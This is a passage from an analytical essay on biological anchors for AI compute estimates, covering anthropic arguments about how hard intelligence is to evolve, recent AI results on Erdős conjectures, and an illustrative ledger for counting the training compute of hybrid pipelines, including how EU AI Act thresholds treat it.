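The anchor also counts only the compute for a single run that succeeded. If human-level intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, engineers who reran evolution would need a million attempts on average, and the expected compute would rise from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Evolution's success on Earth can't by itself rule this out, because of an observation selection effect: people can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced them. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with an extreme case in which intelligence evolves on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still see that evolution had succeeded there, just as they would if intelligence evolved nearly everywhere.

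Philosophers disagree about what our existence implies about how easily intelligence evolves. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from a group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every such being comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so our existence is no evidence of how hard that was. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that people should favor theories on which more observers like them exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many such planets as in the extreme case where it is hard to evolve, and the odds in favor of easy evolution go up by about the same factor. That would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to settling a question about nature with so little observation.

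Someone who accepts only the Self-Sampling Assumption has to look for facts that weren't necessary for observers to exist, such as the evolution of echolocation. People could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins, so finding echolocation here is 100 times more likely if it evolves on every planet where people do than if it evolves on one in a hundred of them.

Clever animals outside the human line provide the same kind of evidence. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved good memories and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks, and elephants also use tools. Evolution therefore produced fairly sophisticated minds several times from the same simple beginning. But all these animals inherited neurons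 from that ancestor, and perhaps also some less obvious feature that was very unlikely to arise. They also don't show that it was easy for evolution to get from abilities like a crow's to those of a person.

The timing of human evolution provides another clue. Suppose intelligence required n "hard steps," each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them by time t is then proportional to tⁿ. If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and people appeared with 1.1 billion left, the share of successful planets that succeed as early as ours did is

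(4.4/5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ.

This probability is 21 percent for seven steps but only about two in ten billion for 100, because with that many steps nearly all successes would come just before the planet became uninhabitable. The model therefore makes it very unlikely that evolution needed hundreds of lucky breaks. It also implies that at most one hard step probably occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

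This evidence supports Cotra's choice to start with the first neurons, since much of the possible bad luck comes before them and concerns problems, such as the origin of cells, that AI developers don't have to solve. Any remaining luck is a reason to doubt that rerunning evolution would work with the amount of computation she estimates, but it doesn't weaken the argument from text. If human brains were a one-in-a-trillion accident, repeating evolution would take a trillion times more computation on average, but existing human writing would contain the same information. That writing would be even more valuable to developers, because they would have no realistic chance of repeating the evolution that made it possible.

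### How much writing reveals about its authors

Text contains information about the brains that produced it only where different brains would have written something different. It contains a lot of information about what people know, how they argue and which mistakes they make, but very little about how they learn, because people whose synapses changed by different rules could still write the same text.

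Developers supply their own learning rule, however, so they don't need to recover the brain's. Gradient descent and the transformer came from engineers, not from the text. Byrnes, who rejects the comparison with evolution, still considers GPT-3 great evidence that a simple algorithm that people understand can acquire a common-sense picture of the world. Karpathy told Patel that the transformer reminded him of a piece of cortex, the brain's outer layer, because it can learn from text, audio or video in much the same way. On this account, a machine has a learning algorithm before it sees any text. That algorithm can use the text to form useful concepts and, as the experiments on in-context learning show, a second, faster way of learning.

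It is harder to say whether prediction recovers *enough*, because the loss weights every token equally. Suppose a 5,000-token mathematical proof depends on one surprising step, to which a model assigns a probability of 1 in 32. Learning to predict that step with certainty would save log₂ 32 = 5 bits, or 0.001 bits per token, out of a loss of perhaps 2 or 3 bits per token. Slightly better spelling or phrasing could reduce the loss more. Gradient descent does eventually learn rare and difficult patterns, but a model can predict text very well and still lack the abilities that developers most want.

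Other things hardly appear in writing, including muscle control, drives such as hunger, and unspoken skills such as a video editor's sense of when a scene has gone on too long. Some of these gaps may take few resources to fill.

Drives are a good example. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that calculates rewards. He expects engineers to ignore most of the reward part and write their own, since an AI has no heartbeat to regulate and no need to fear spiders. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) suggests many possible reward signals, including exam results, profits, error rates and energy use. A neural network could combine them to suit a user's goal and adjust the combination when the user was dissatisfied. Such a reward might take very little computation, but choosing one that makes a machine do what people want is a separate and much harder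 problem.

Physical skills need practice, in simulation or on real robots. Developers can record professionals at work to capture what they don't write down. Both methods take a lot of data, but neither obviously requires searching for a new kind of learner.

The expensive gap would be in the learning algorithm itself. Suppose gradient descent can't be made to learn as efficiently as a brain, and nobody can think of anything better. Developers might then have to search through many possible algorithms. Testing a million of them, each for a human lifetime of computation, would take

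10⁶ × 10²⁴ FLOP = 10³⁰ FLOP.

This is 2,000 times the estimate for Grok 4 but eleven orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. A million trials may not be enough, and natural selection went through far more. But engineers can choose which algorithms to try, whereas mutations are random.

### Whether imitation stops at the human level

Silver and Sutton accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities, but they argue that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important subjects. One reason, they think, is that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model. A deeper reason is that the data doesn't contain discoveries people haven't made, such as new theorems. Training a model to please human judges creates a similar limit, because the judges won't reward a strategy if they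 don't realize how good it is.

Silver and Sutton illustrate the point with the history of physics. A machine that learned from the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a stone's fall by the stone's spirit, and one that learned from the reasoning of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved between these ways of thinking by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton believe that a machine without such tests would only repeat the beliefs of its time.

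An imitator can still be more accurate than the people it imitates. Suppose many authors answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. A perfect imitator also gives the right answer a probability of 60 percent, so if it always picks the more probable answer, it is right every time. The same effect explains why 20 people together do better than one on the grammar test used in the BabyLM Challenge. But it works only when people make different mistakes, so it would not have helped when nearly everyone believed in the stone's spirit.

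A model that has read widely can also combine ideas that no single person has come across together. The best evidence of this comes from recent results in mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine, one AI solution to a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to it before, and within days related methods had solved other important problems.

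Announcements like this are hard to evaluate because companies seldom report their failures. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions already in the literature.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports a more careful test. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and important enough that a solution by a person would merit a paper in a leading journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of 72 hours and $300 of computing. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, resolved two of the conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

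Further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, brought the total to five:

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| How small the numbers in a set can be if all its subsets have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Whether nearly two-colorable infinite graphs can need infinitely many colors | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
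| How many primes must divide the sums of pairs of numbers in a set | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Which graphs must contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| How fast the number of edges can grow in graphs that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Erdős's conjecture about subset sums dates from 1931 and may have been his oldest open problem. Every subset of the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a different sum, and the largest of the first n is 2ⁿ⁻¹, or half of 2ⁿ. Erdős believed that in any set of n numbers with this property, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

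By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the running list in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The models that Epoch AI tested could not have memorized these solutions, since their latest published training-data cutoff was in June.

These results show that a system that began by imitating people can find things people haven't found, which rules out a strong version of the ceiling. They are weaker evidence of wholly original thinking. Adamczewski and Bloom note that many solutions to open problems rearrange known ideas, and that experts need time to tell whether a proof contains an important new one. But human mathematicians also make much of their progress by rearranging known ideas.

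Silver and Sutton's claim is about imitation alone, and the Erdős results don't test it. OpenAI has trained its reasoning models by reinforcement learning since 2024. Astra also worked for up to 84 hours on a successful attempt, with feedback from a program that checked whether each proof was valid. A fairer test would give the same pretrained model, before any reinforcement learning, the same tools and budget. The experiments by Yue and colleagues suggest that such a model might do better than people expect if given enough attempts, but they used much smaller models and far easier problems.

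Silver and Sutton's leading example, AlphaProof, also combines human data with reinforcement learning. DeepMind's system for the International Mathematical Olympiad started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. The disagreement is therefore more about how much further human data can take a system than about whether it is useful. The evidence supports a modified fourth premise, in which a model goes beyond its text by practicing on problems whose answers can be checked.

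Practice of this kind can take far less computation than evolution did. Epoch AI's attempts with Astra used over $220,000 of computing, or about 2 × 10²³ FLOP at very roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. That is less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. This figure excludes the computation used to train Astra, but that is also tiny compared with evolution's.

But mathematics is an unusually favorable case. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom mentioned theorem proving as an environment that takes little computation to simulate, and a checker can judge a proof within minutes. A system that designs drugs has to wait for trials, no matter how much computing power it has. Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that their test covers only solving problems, and in much of mathematics the harder part is finding the right question.

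A ceiling on imitation would matter less for the economic side of the argument. Cotra's transformative model doesn't have to be superhuman at anything, because many copies of a competent worker could transform the economy. But those copies would still have to learn new jobs and deal with situations nobody had described, as competent people do.

### An agent that learns without human text

David Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build a system that learns from experience alone. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investment body, announced its backing in April. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, summarizes the plan for another investor as "No pre-training. No imitation." Both investors are describing an ambition and have money in the company, but the project is a useful comparison because its agent would inherit nothing from text.

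An agent trained without human text would still inherit much from its designers. They choose the network and the rule for updating it, decide what counts as a reward, and build the environment, which Huang and Lin call "a world built to teach it." Byrnes makes a similar point about AlphaStar, whose learning algorithm combined half a dozen techniques written by people. The designers learned their trade from other people's writing, so human text would still affect the agent indirectly.

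A project would need as much computation as evolution only if its designers contributed nothing, and no real project works this way. DeepMind's first AlphaGo began by imitating expert games of Go. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero's whole training took less computation than the world's nervous systems do in a second, by Cotra's estimate. People had supplied the rules of Go, the learning algorithm and a simulator that took almost no computation to run.

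A general agent would need computation for a different purpose, to rediscover what people have learned since they began to talk. Huang and Lin hope that Ineffable's system will rediscover language, science and mathematics before going beyond them. About 100 billion people have ever lived, so repeating all their thinking at 10²⁴ FLOP per lifetime would take at most about 10³⁵ FLOP. A well-designed agent might need far less, since most people never tried to discover anything.

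Developers avoid most of the computation that evolution needed whether or not they train on text, because they start with learning algorithms that people designed. Training on text also spares a model from rediscovering what human culture has accumulated, and makes it competent enough at the start for reinforcement learning to have successes to reward. This fits Byrnes's view better than Trask's. If Ineffable's agent succeeds with a practical amount of computing, text will have been convenient but unnecessary. If it fails while models trained on text keep improving, that will be evidence that text supplies something designers don't know how to build.

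In both cases, developers avoid repeating work that somebody or something else has already done, but this doesn't change how much work it took originally. An estimate of what an AI company must spend can leave out evolution's computation, but an estimate of how hard it is to produce intelligence on a planet without any has to include it. If a machine needs an ability that neither evolution nor culture ever developed, its makers will have to develop that ability themselves.

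### When an upper bound stops being useful

Many people use the evolution anchor as an upper bound. If repeating evolution would work, then the smallest amount of computation that produces a transformative model, R, can't be more than the cost of repeating it:

R ≤ 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Every other method that works also sets an upper bound on R, and only the lowest bound matters. If a company built a transformative model with 10³⁰ FLOP, R would be at most 10³⁰. The bound of 10⁴¹ would still hold, but it would add no information.

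No company has built such a model, so for now the usefulness of the bound depends on what a person already believes. Anyone who accepts the bound has to move whatever probability they gave to requirements above 10⁴¹ FLOP to lower values. That is a large change for someone who gave them 40 percent, perhaps because machine intelligence seems close to impossible, and a very small one for someone who gave them 1 percent. Models trained with something like 10²⁶ FLOP can write programs and settle old conjectures, which is a good reason to be closer to 1 percent, though it doesn't prove that the remaining abilities will need little compute.

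The criticisms of the anchor's size also matter most to people whose main reason to expect transformative AI is that computers will eventually be able to repeat evolution. Adding seven orders of magnitude of computation to simulate soil is a serious problem for their argument, but it makes almost no difference to someone who expects training on text and reinforcement learning to lead to transformative AI with a tiny fraction of that computation.

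The bound of 10⁴¹ FLOP could become useful again if progress stalled and researchers ran out of ideas for producing an ability that models still lacked. Evolutionary search might then be the only remaining method known to have worked. But researchers would start from the best existing models and search only for the missing ability, so the bound would still be a poor estimate of the compute needed.

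## How to count the compute of a hybrid pipeline

Comparing an AI project with the biological anchors requires a figure for the project's own computation. Most leading models now come from a hybrid pipeline, which combines pretraining on human text with reinforcement fine-tuning and, often, text written by another model. No single total suits every question about such a pipeline. A ledger that lists each use of computation separately lets readers add up only the entries relevant to their question.

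### A ledger for an imaginary model

Suppose a developer builds a model with 10¹¹ active parameters, meaning that it uses 100 billion weights on each token. The developer pretrains it on 3 × 10¹³ tokens of human text, twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3. These numbers, like all the others in the example, are illustrative assumptions. By the 6 × N × D rule, pretraining takes

6 × 10¹¹ × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

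Next, the developer has a "teacher", a larger model with 10¹² active parameters, write another 10¹³ tokens of explanations and worked solutions. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per weight, because the program doesn't have to work out any corrections. The writing therefore takes

2 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is more compute than the smaller model's entire pretraining used, for a third as many tokens. Training the smaller model, or "student", on the new text then adds 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

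Finally, the student generates 10¹³ tokens of rollouts during reinforcement fine-tuning and trains on them:

(2 + 6) × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of generating synthetic data, in which the developer uses compute to find good solutions and then trains the model to predict them. The ledger likewise has two entries each for the teacher's text and the rollouts. One is the compute used to generate them, which depends on the size of the model that writes, and the other is the compute used to train on them, which depends on the size of the model that learns.

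| Entry | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Student pretrains on human text | 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Teacher writes text | 2 × 10¹² × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Student trains on the teacher's text | 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Student generates rollouts | 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Student trains on rollouts | 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| **Total** | | **5.2 × 10²⁵** |

The calculation assumes that the developer keeps all the text the teacher generates. If the developer keeps only one draft in ten, generating the text takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, several times as much as everything else in the table.

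It also assumes that the student trains on every rollout. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got better results by dropping problems on which all the rollouts earned the same reward, since these provide no signal. If the developer drops half the rollouts after generating them, reinforcement fine-tuning takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 8 × 10²⁴.

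The table has no entry for scoring the rollouts. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute of reinforcement fine-tuning into generating attempts, updating the model and running any model that provides feedback. Running a unit test takes almost no compute, but a judge model as large as the student would add 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it read every rollout once.

Long rollouts can add much more, because the 2 and 6 FLOP per weight leave out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. Suppose the student has 80 layers and represents each token by a list of 10,000 numbers, which gives a standard transformer about 10¹¹ weights. Averaged over a rollout of n tokens, the comparisons take about

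2 × 80 × 10,000 × n FLOP per token.

For a rollout of 10,000 tokens, attention adds 8 percent to the 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP the weights require. At 125,000 tokens it adds as much as the weights require, which doubles the compute for reinforcement fine-tuning. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a 2026 announcement from a company that makes AI programming tools, rollouts can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Newer designs whose attention needs less compute would reduce the extra computation.

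### Why the cost in dollars looks different

The same number of FLOP costs more in reinforcement fine-tuning than in pretraining, because chips are idle more of the time while a model generates text. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix, so they evidently consider the figure very uncertain.

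At 25 percent for pretraining and 10 percent for reinforcement learning, with chips that cost $2.25 an hour and peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the imaginary model's costs are:

| Stage | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on human text | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 20 million | $45 million |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | 8 × 10²⁴ | 22 million | $51 million |

Reinforcement fine-tuning accounts for 31 percent of the FLOP in these two stages but 53 percent of the cost. The share of its budget that a company reports spending on reinforcement learning can therefore differ greatly from the share of FLOP.

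### Failed runs, experiments and use

Developers also run a lot of computation that never changes the final model's weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, says the first one to three runs will fail and recommends adding 20 to 30 percent to the budget for them. At 25 percent, failed reinforcement runs add 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the total.

Experiments and other development work take far more compute than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6 percent of it on the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The rest went to work such as small-scale tests, generating synthetic data and training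 models that the companies never released.

The imaginary student's own training, without the teacher's writing, takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If this is between 9.6 and 22.6 percent of the developer's total, the total is

3.2 × 10²⁵ / 0.226 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 3.2 × 10²⁵ / 0.096 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Subtracting the student's training, the teacher's writing and the failed reinforcement runs leaves about 0.9 to 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for experiments. This estimate is probably too high, because the percentages measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does. The percentages are also rough. MiniMax's falls to about 12 percent without its video models, one of which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train.

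Use of the finished model needs its own entry. If users have the student read and write 10¹⁴ tokens, this takes

2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Each token takes 6 FLOP per weight in training and 2 in use, so a model of any size uses more compute in inference than in pretraining once it has processed more than three times as many tokens as it trained on. For the student, that threshold is 9 × 10¹³ tokens. The entry for inference compute is likely to grow. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had increased 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had increased 2.6-fold.

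### What the human text would cost

The ledger has no entry for writing the 3 × 10¹³ tokens of human text, because the developer did none of that work. But one can estimate how much the authors' brains computed as they wrote. At three-quarters of a word per token and 40 words a minute, the writing took

(3 × 10¹³ × 0.75 words) / (40 words per minute) × 60 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹³ seconds,

or about a million years. At the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Cotra uses for the brain, this comes to

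3.4 × 10¹³ s × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP,

nearly 2,000 times the student's pretraining.

Every number in this estimate is open to question. It assumes forty words a minute, which is an ordinary typing speed. Someone who spends an eight-hour day on a 500-word page writes about one word a minute, which would raise the estimate 40-fold, and a scientific article may report years of work. But websites are full of copied and automatically generated text that took nobody any time to write.

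Authors also have to grow up and learn something before they can write. Suppose a billion people wrote the text, at an average of 22,500 words each. Charging the ledger with a whole lifetime for each of them gives

10⁹ people × 10²⁴ FLOP = 10³³ FLOP,

about 30,000 times as much as the writing. Most of this is arguably not a cost of the text at all. At 40 words a minute, each person would have written for less than ten hours, and nearly everything else they did had nothing to do with training a language model.

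Human authors, like the teacher, produce text for the student. The time they spent writing corresponds to the teacher's generation of text, and the lives that prepared them to write correspond to its training. Human authors also depend on the evolution of their brains. At 40 words a minute, a brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP for each token it writes, about 500 times as much as the teacher. A developer can therefore add text with far less compute by using a model than by simulating people, but only because people had already written enough text to train the model.

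### How double counting arises

Suppose the teacher trained on the same 3 × 10¹³ tokens of human text. With ten times as many active parameters as the student, it needed

6 × 10¹² × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If a teacher model takes 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and then writes text for ten students, and each student's developer counts all of the teacher's training, the ten totals together include 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP for training that happened once. If each student later teaches ten more, and their developers count the same way, the next hundred totals together include 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the original teacher alone.

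To avoid counting the teacher's training twice, one can count toward each student only the compute used to generate its text, and leave the teacher's training in the teacher's own total. Another method is to divide that training among all the tokens the teacher generates. If the teacher generates 10¹⁵ tokens before its developer retires it, and 10¹³ of them go to one student, that student's share is 1 percent, or 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both methods give totals that can be added across models, but the second requires knowing in advance how many tokens the teacher will generate.

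Counting only the compute used to generate the teacher's text can greatly understate how much a student depends on its teacher. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens and Claude were the size of the imaginary teacher, generating them would have taken about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.3 percent of the imaginary student's pretraining compute. Patel thinks this kind of copying helps explain why open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A company with no stronger model to copy would have to get the same data from another source.

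An industry total can also double-count human text. Developers train on many of the same web pages, so adding 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for each model's text would count the same people's writing repeatedly.

### Which entries answer which question

| Question | Entries to include | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| How much would it take to train the student again, with the same data and known methods? | The student's training on human text, teacher's text and rollouts, including generating the rollouts | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
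| How much will a similar new model take? | The same, plus the teacher's writing, failed runs and experiments | 1.4 to 3.3 × 10²⁶ |
| How much would it take a company with no access to a teacher? | The same, plus the teacher's training, once | 3.2 to 5.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Does the student pass the European Union's threshold? | The student's training, the rollouts and the teacher's writing | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |
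| How much would it take without human text? | Whatever replaces the text, plus training | Unknown; about 3 × 10²⁸ if simulated adults wrote it, and 10³³ if they also had to grow up |

The compute needed to repeat a training run and the compute needed to develop a model may rank two models differently. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* uses "training compute" to mean only the final run. On that measure, OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. But GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, since OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

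Without human text, a developer would lose the pretraining data, the text generated by the teacher, and any judge built from a language model, because the teacher and the judge also learned from human text. The figures in the last row give the compute for one very literal replacement, in which simulated people write everything again. An agent that learned from experience alone might need far less, so these figures are not a minimum.

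The biological anchors differ in the same way. The lifetime anchor covers a single learner, so the natural comparison is with one training run. The evolution anchor includes every animal that failed, so a fair comparison should also include the developer's failed runs and experiments. Including them raises the imaginary model's total from 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to at most 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes little difference when the anchor is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

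### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

Epoch AI keeps the largest public database of training runs and explains its method in a guide to the data (Epoch AI's *Estimation*). If a developer has published the model's size and the amount of data, Epoch AI counts operations, using the 6 × N × D rule for language models. Otherwise, it multiplies the time spent on the chips by their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they probably reached. OpenAI reported, for instance, that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days on a V100 chip. With a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and an assumed 30 percent utilization, this gives

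2,500 days × 86,400 s × (1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

When a developer publishes almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can estimate its compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. For hybrid pipelines, this method could overestimate the size of the training run, because a model may score well due to unusually good data from a teacher. Epoch AI tries to reduce the problem by comparing models with similar algorithmic efficiency. It also warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, since the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

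Epoch AI calls an estimate speculative when it is 90 percent confident that the true value is within a factor of 31 in either direction. Its estimate for GPT-4 is typically speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware. For the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP usually given for GPT-4, the range would be about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. Its total for a model includes the pretraining compute of any existing model the developer built on. This works for measuring the compute that went into one model, but adding the totals of several models built on the same base would count that base several times. Denain and Wu needed a company's total, so they counted each base model only once.

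### What the European Commission counts

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate this training compute. The general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, but several entries in the ledger are exceptions.

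| Included | Not included |
|---|---|
| Computation that directly updates the model's weights | Experiments that help only by teaching the developer's staff something |
| Generating model-written data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Generating model-written data that anyone can obtain |
| Training any existing weights that the developer starts from or merges in | Training a teacher whose outputs the model learns from |
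| | Training a reward model |
| | Evaluations and safety tests |

The European Commission gives the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the ten. Leaving out the teacher's training avoids the double counting described above. Under the same rule, rollouts in reinforcement fine-tuning count even if they earn no reward, because they are private model-written data. Running a reward model, as opposed to training one, isn't on the list, but the general rule seems to include it.

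The imaginary student's compute is 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP under these rules, about five times the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, and an error of that size would not bring the total below the threshold.

Whether a smaller student exceeds the threshold could depend on whether the teacher's text is public. A model with 10¹⁰ active parameters, trained on the same human and teacher-written text, needs 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its own training. Counting the teacher's private text raises the total to 2.2 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. If the teacher's developer published the text, the total would fall back to 2.4 × 10²⁴, although the model would be the same. The Commission excludes public synthetic data for a practical reason, because it can be impossible to tell apart from other public data, but the exclusion doesn't make the total a better measure of what the model can do.

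A developer may not know how much compute the teacher used. If the developer buys text through another company's service, it pays by the token and usually doesn't know how many active parameters the teacher has.

There is a separate dispute over whether 10²⁵ FLOP is still a useful threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one.

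### Published shares of reinforcement learning

Few developers have said how much of their training compute goes to reinforcement learning, and those who have use different measures.

| Model | What the developer disclosed about reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75 percent of pretraining |
| OpenAI's o3 (2025) | More than 10 times as much as for o1 |
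| xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | Roughly 10 times as much as for Grok 3 |
| Cursor's Composer 1.5 (2026) | 20 times as much as for Composer 1; all post-training together exceeded pretraining |

Khatri and colleagues collected the first three figures. DeepSeek's is the only one with an absolute amount, and it seems to compare chip time. The share of FLOP was probably much smaller. DeepSeek-R1-Zero uses 37 billion weights per token, and DeepSeek pretrained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If its 5.3 million attempts averaged 8,000 tokens, reinforcement learning took

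8 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (5.3 × 10⁶ × 8,000) ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP,

or about 0.4 percent of pretraining. This would mean that the chips reached only 3 or 4 percent of their peak speed, which is low but within the range in Denain and Wu's appendix.

The figures for o3 and Grok 4 show how much reinforcement learning compute grew, but not how large it became relative to pretraining. A tenfold increase would bring it to 10 percent of pretraining compute if it started at 1 percent, and to 100 percent if it started at 10 percent.

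The clearest recent disclosure is Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026). Cursor used 20 times as much reinforcement learning as for its previous model, starting from the same pretrained network, and spent more compute after pretraining than on pretraining. If nearly all of that later compute went to reinforcement learning, the previous model's reinforcement learning must have used at least about 5 percent as much compute as pretraining. But Cursor didn't disclose the FLOP count or the network's size, and a company could reach this ratio with much less compute if its pretrained model was modest rather than very large.

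The compute of later Composer models is harder to count because Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both start from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Rush describes in *A technical report on Composer 2* how Cursor continued the pretraining on text with a lot of code and then applied reinforcement learning. Cursor didn't have to pay for Moonshot's part of the pretraining, but a count of the compute that produced Composer 2 has to include it. Composer 2.5 used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, according to its announcement, which doesn't give the number of tasks or the share of compute used for reinforcement learning.

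OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published the total training compute of their leading 2026 models or how it was divided among stages. They also don't say how many of the training tokens other models generated. Reinforcement learning for these models could have used a small fraction of the compute that pretraining used, or more than pretraining, and outsiders have to guess at the missing figures.

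### What more reinforcement learning achieves

Even a complete ledger wouldn't show how capable a model is, because a FLOP of reinforcement learning and a FLOP of pretraining can have very different effects. Khatri and colleagues measured the returns to reinforcement learning in experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion weights on math problems, and tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. They found that the pass rate R depends on training compute C roughly as

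R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For their best method, B was about 2.

| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 8 | 98.5% |

In the middle of the curve, each doubling adds 30 percentage points, which looks like the steady improvement with the logarithm of training time that Amodei described to Patel. The next two doublings add only 14 and 4.5 points. A company could therefore see steady progress for a while and still be close to the ceiling for its current model and tasks.

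Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their largest run, and the results up to 100,000 hours followed the curve closely. But the fit applies to one model and one set of training problems, and changing the method can move the ceiling, A. Doing the network's final calculations at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Allowing longer rollouts also raised it, although training was slower at first.

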